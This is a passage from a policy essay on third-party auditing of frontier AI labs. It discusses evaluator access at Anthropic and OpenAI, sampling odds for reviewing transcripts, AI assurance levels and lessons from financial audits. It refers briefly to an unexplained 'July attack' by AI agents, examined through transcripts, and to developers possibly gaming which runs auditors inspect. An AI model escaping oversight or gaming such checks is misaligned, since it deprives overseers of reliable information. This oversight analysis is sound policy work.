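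None of the four assessors is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, as thezvi pointed out. Someone with that job could have asked in June why a confirmed alert did not stop the run.

### How much a small team can find and change

METR's access at Anthropic has a different weakness, the small size of the team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with documents and to leave some things unreviewed.

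Krell is right that a small team will miss things, but what it misses depends on how it chooses what to read. If evaluators read a random tenth of a developer's transcripts, they have a 10 percent chance of seeing something that happened in only one run. If it happened in 50 runs, they have a more than 99 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of seeing it at least once. A small team can therefore find recurring behavior much more reliably than isolated disasters, as long as the evaluators draw the sample themselves.

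The November teams also have far more time than their predecessors. If Apollo's six people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 500 working days. The two researchers in the summer pilot had about 32 between them, and the three investigators of the July attack had at most 18 on site.

Giving evaluators more time does not help if nobody acts on their findings. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from Federal Reserve examiners, who had both the access and the legal power that AI evaluators lack. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive its unredacted findings. The published terms set no deadline for the committee to respond. It would help to add a duty to answer each serious finding in writing within, say, 30 days, and to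 let the evaluators test the fix.

### Levels of assurance

In an *audit*, the auditor judges whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the most advanced developers examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, its information security and how it makes safety decisions. This would cover things that a test of one model can't show, such as whether managers listen to the people who run the test.

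Four proposed *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) indicate how far readers can trust an audit. AAL-1 is current best practice in AI, in which auditors still rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks across the organisation. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

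A developer might claim that its agents can't reach the internet during tests. An auditor at the lowest level might test one sandbox that the company had prepared. At the next level, the auditor might choose several past runs, inspect their network logs and question the staff who set them up. At the top level, the auditor would also need proof that the company had not hidden any runs, which is very hard to obtain when the company controls all the records.

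Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. METR's access at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2. OpenAI's agreements, which cover selected models and questions, look closer to AAL-1.

They also want audit findings to expire automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, because a change to a model or its software can make a correct conclusion misleading within days. By that standard, the October summary of OpenAI's monitoring had expired before the public could read it. The paper's contributors include employees of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who could gain work if developers adopted its recommendations. But several of the recommendations, including one for a body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, would restrict such organisations.

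### Audit laws and the White House Accord

Every arrangement described so far depends on the developer's consent. Illinois, whose incident-reporting law takes effect in 2027, will also require annual audits from 2028. With a legal duty, a developer can't avoid review by refusing to invite anyone, but it can still look for a lenient auditor unless the state also controls who can do the audits.

California's auditor registry is relevant to that second problem. A public list lets customers and officials see who offers audits and makes it easier to connect an auditor with its earlier reports. But if the entry requirements are low, being listed can make any auditor look respectable. A registry is much more useful if officials can check a sample of each auditor's work and remove those whose work is poor.

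President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to work with outside "auditors or evaluators", which seems to cover both a full audit of a company and a study of one training run.

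ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its November agreements as support for its commitments under the Accord. That is plausible, as thezvi accepts, but Altman's promise of employee-like access went further. A company that measures itself against the weaker commitment can truthfully say it kept that commitment without meeting the stronger one.

### What financial auditing learned about conflicts of interest

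US law has required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, but the companies pay their auditors. In 2000 Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen risked losing both fees if it challenged Enron's managers. Enron collapsed the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits in accounts that Andersen had approved.

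In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. It also made independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, and required an audit's lead partner to step aside after five years. If an auditor takes a top finance job at a client, the firm generally can't audit that client for a year. Congress also set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that inspects audit firms' work and can fine or ban them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with standards that need government approval.

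These rules did not end bad audits. In 2023 the oversight board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46 percent of the audits it inspected. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, paid $50 million in 2019 partly because staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork beforehand. An AI developer could do something similar if it knew which runs an evaluator would examine.

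In 2020, €1.9 billion in cash at the German payments company Wirecard turned out not to exist, although the audit firm EY had approved the company's accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee without asking the bank that supposedly held the money. The investigators of the July attack avoided a similar mistake by checking OpenAI's transcripts against the agents' message board.

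The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from a field experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) compared factories that hired their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were randomly assigned. A central fund paid the assigned auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the legal limit, and their factories also reduced their pollution. The experiment made several changes at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging an AI developer's safety practices.

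METR takes no fees for its risk assessments, but it still depends on developers for access. Even an evaluator funded by donations needs either the developer's permission or a legal right of access. A rule modelled on Gujarat would have a public body assign the evaluator and give it a right of entry, so that the evaluator could not lose its next assignment for writing a critical report.

Such a system would need many more evaluators than exist today. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which would cover less than five months of what OpenAI was spending to review its old tests. Cooling-off periods work for accountants but could make the shortage of evaluators worse. OpenAI's protocols include them for assessors, and they make it harder for a reviewer to please a future employer. But the people best qualified to examine a training run often learned how at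 an AI company, and they can't evaluate anyone while they wait.
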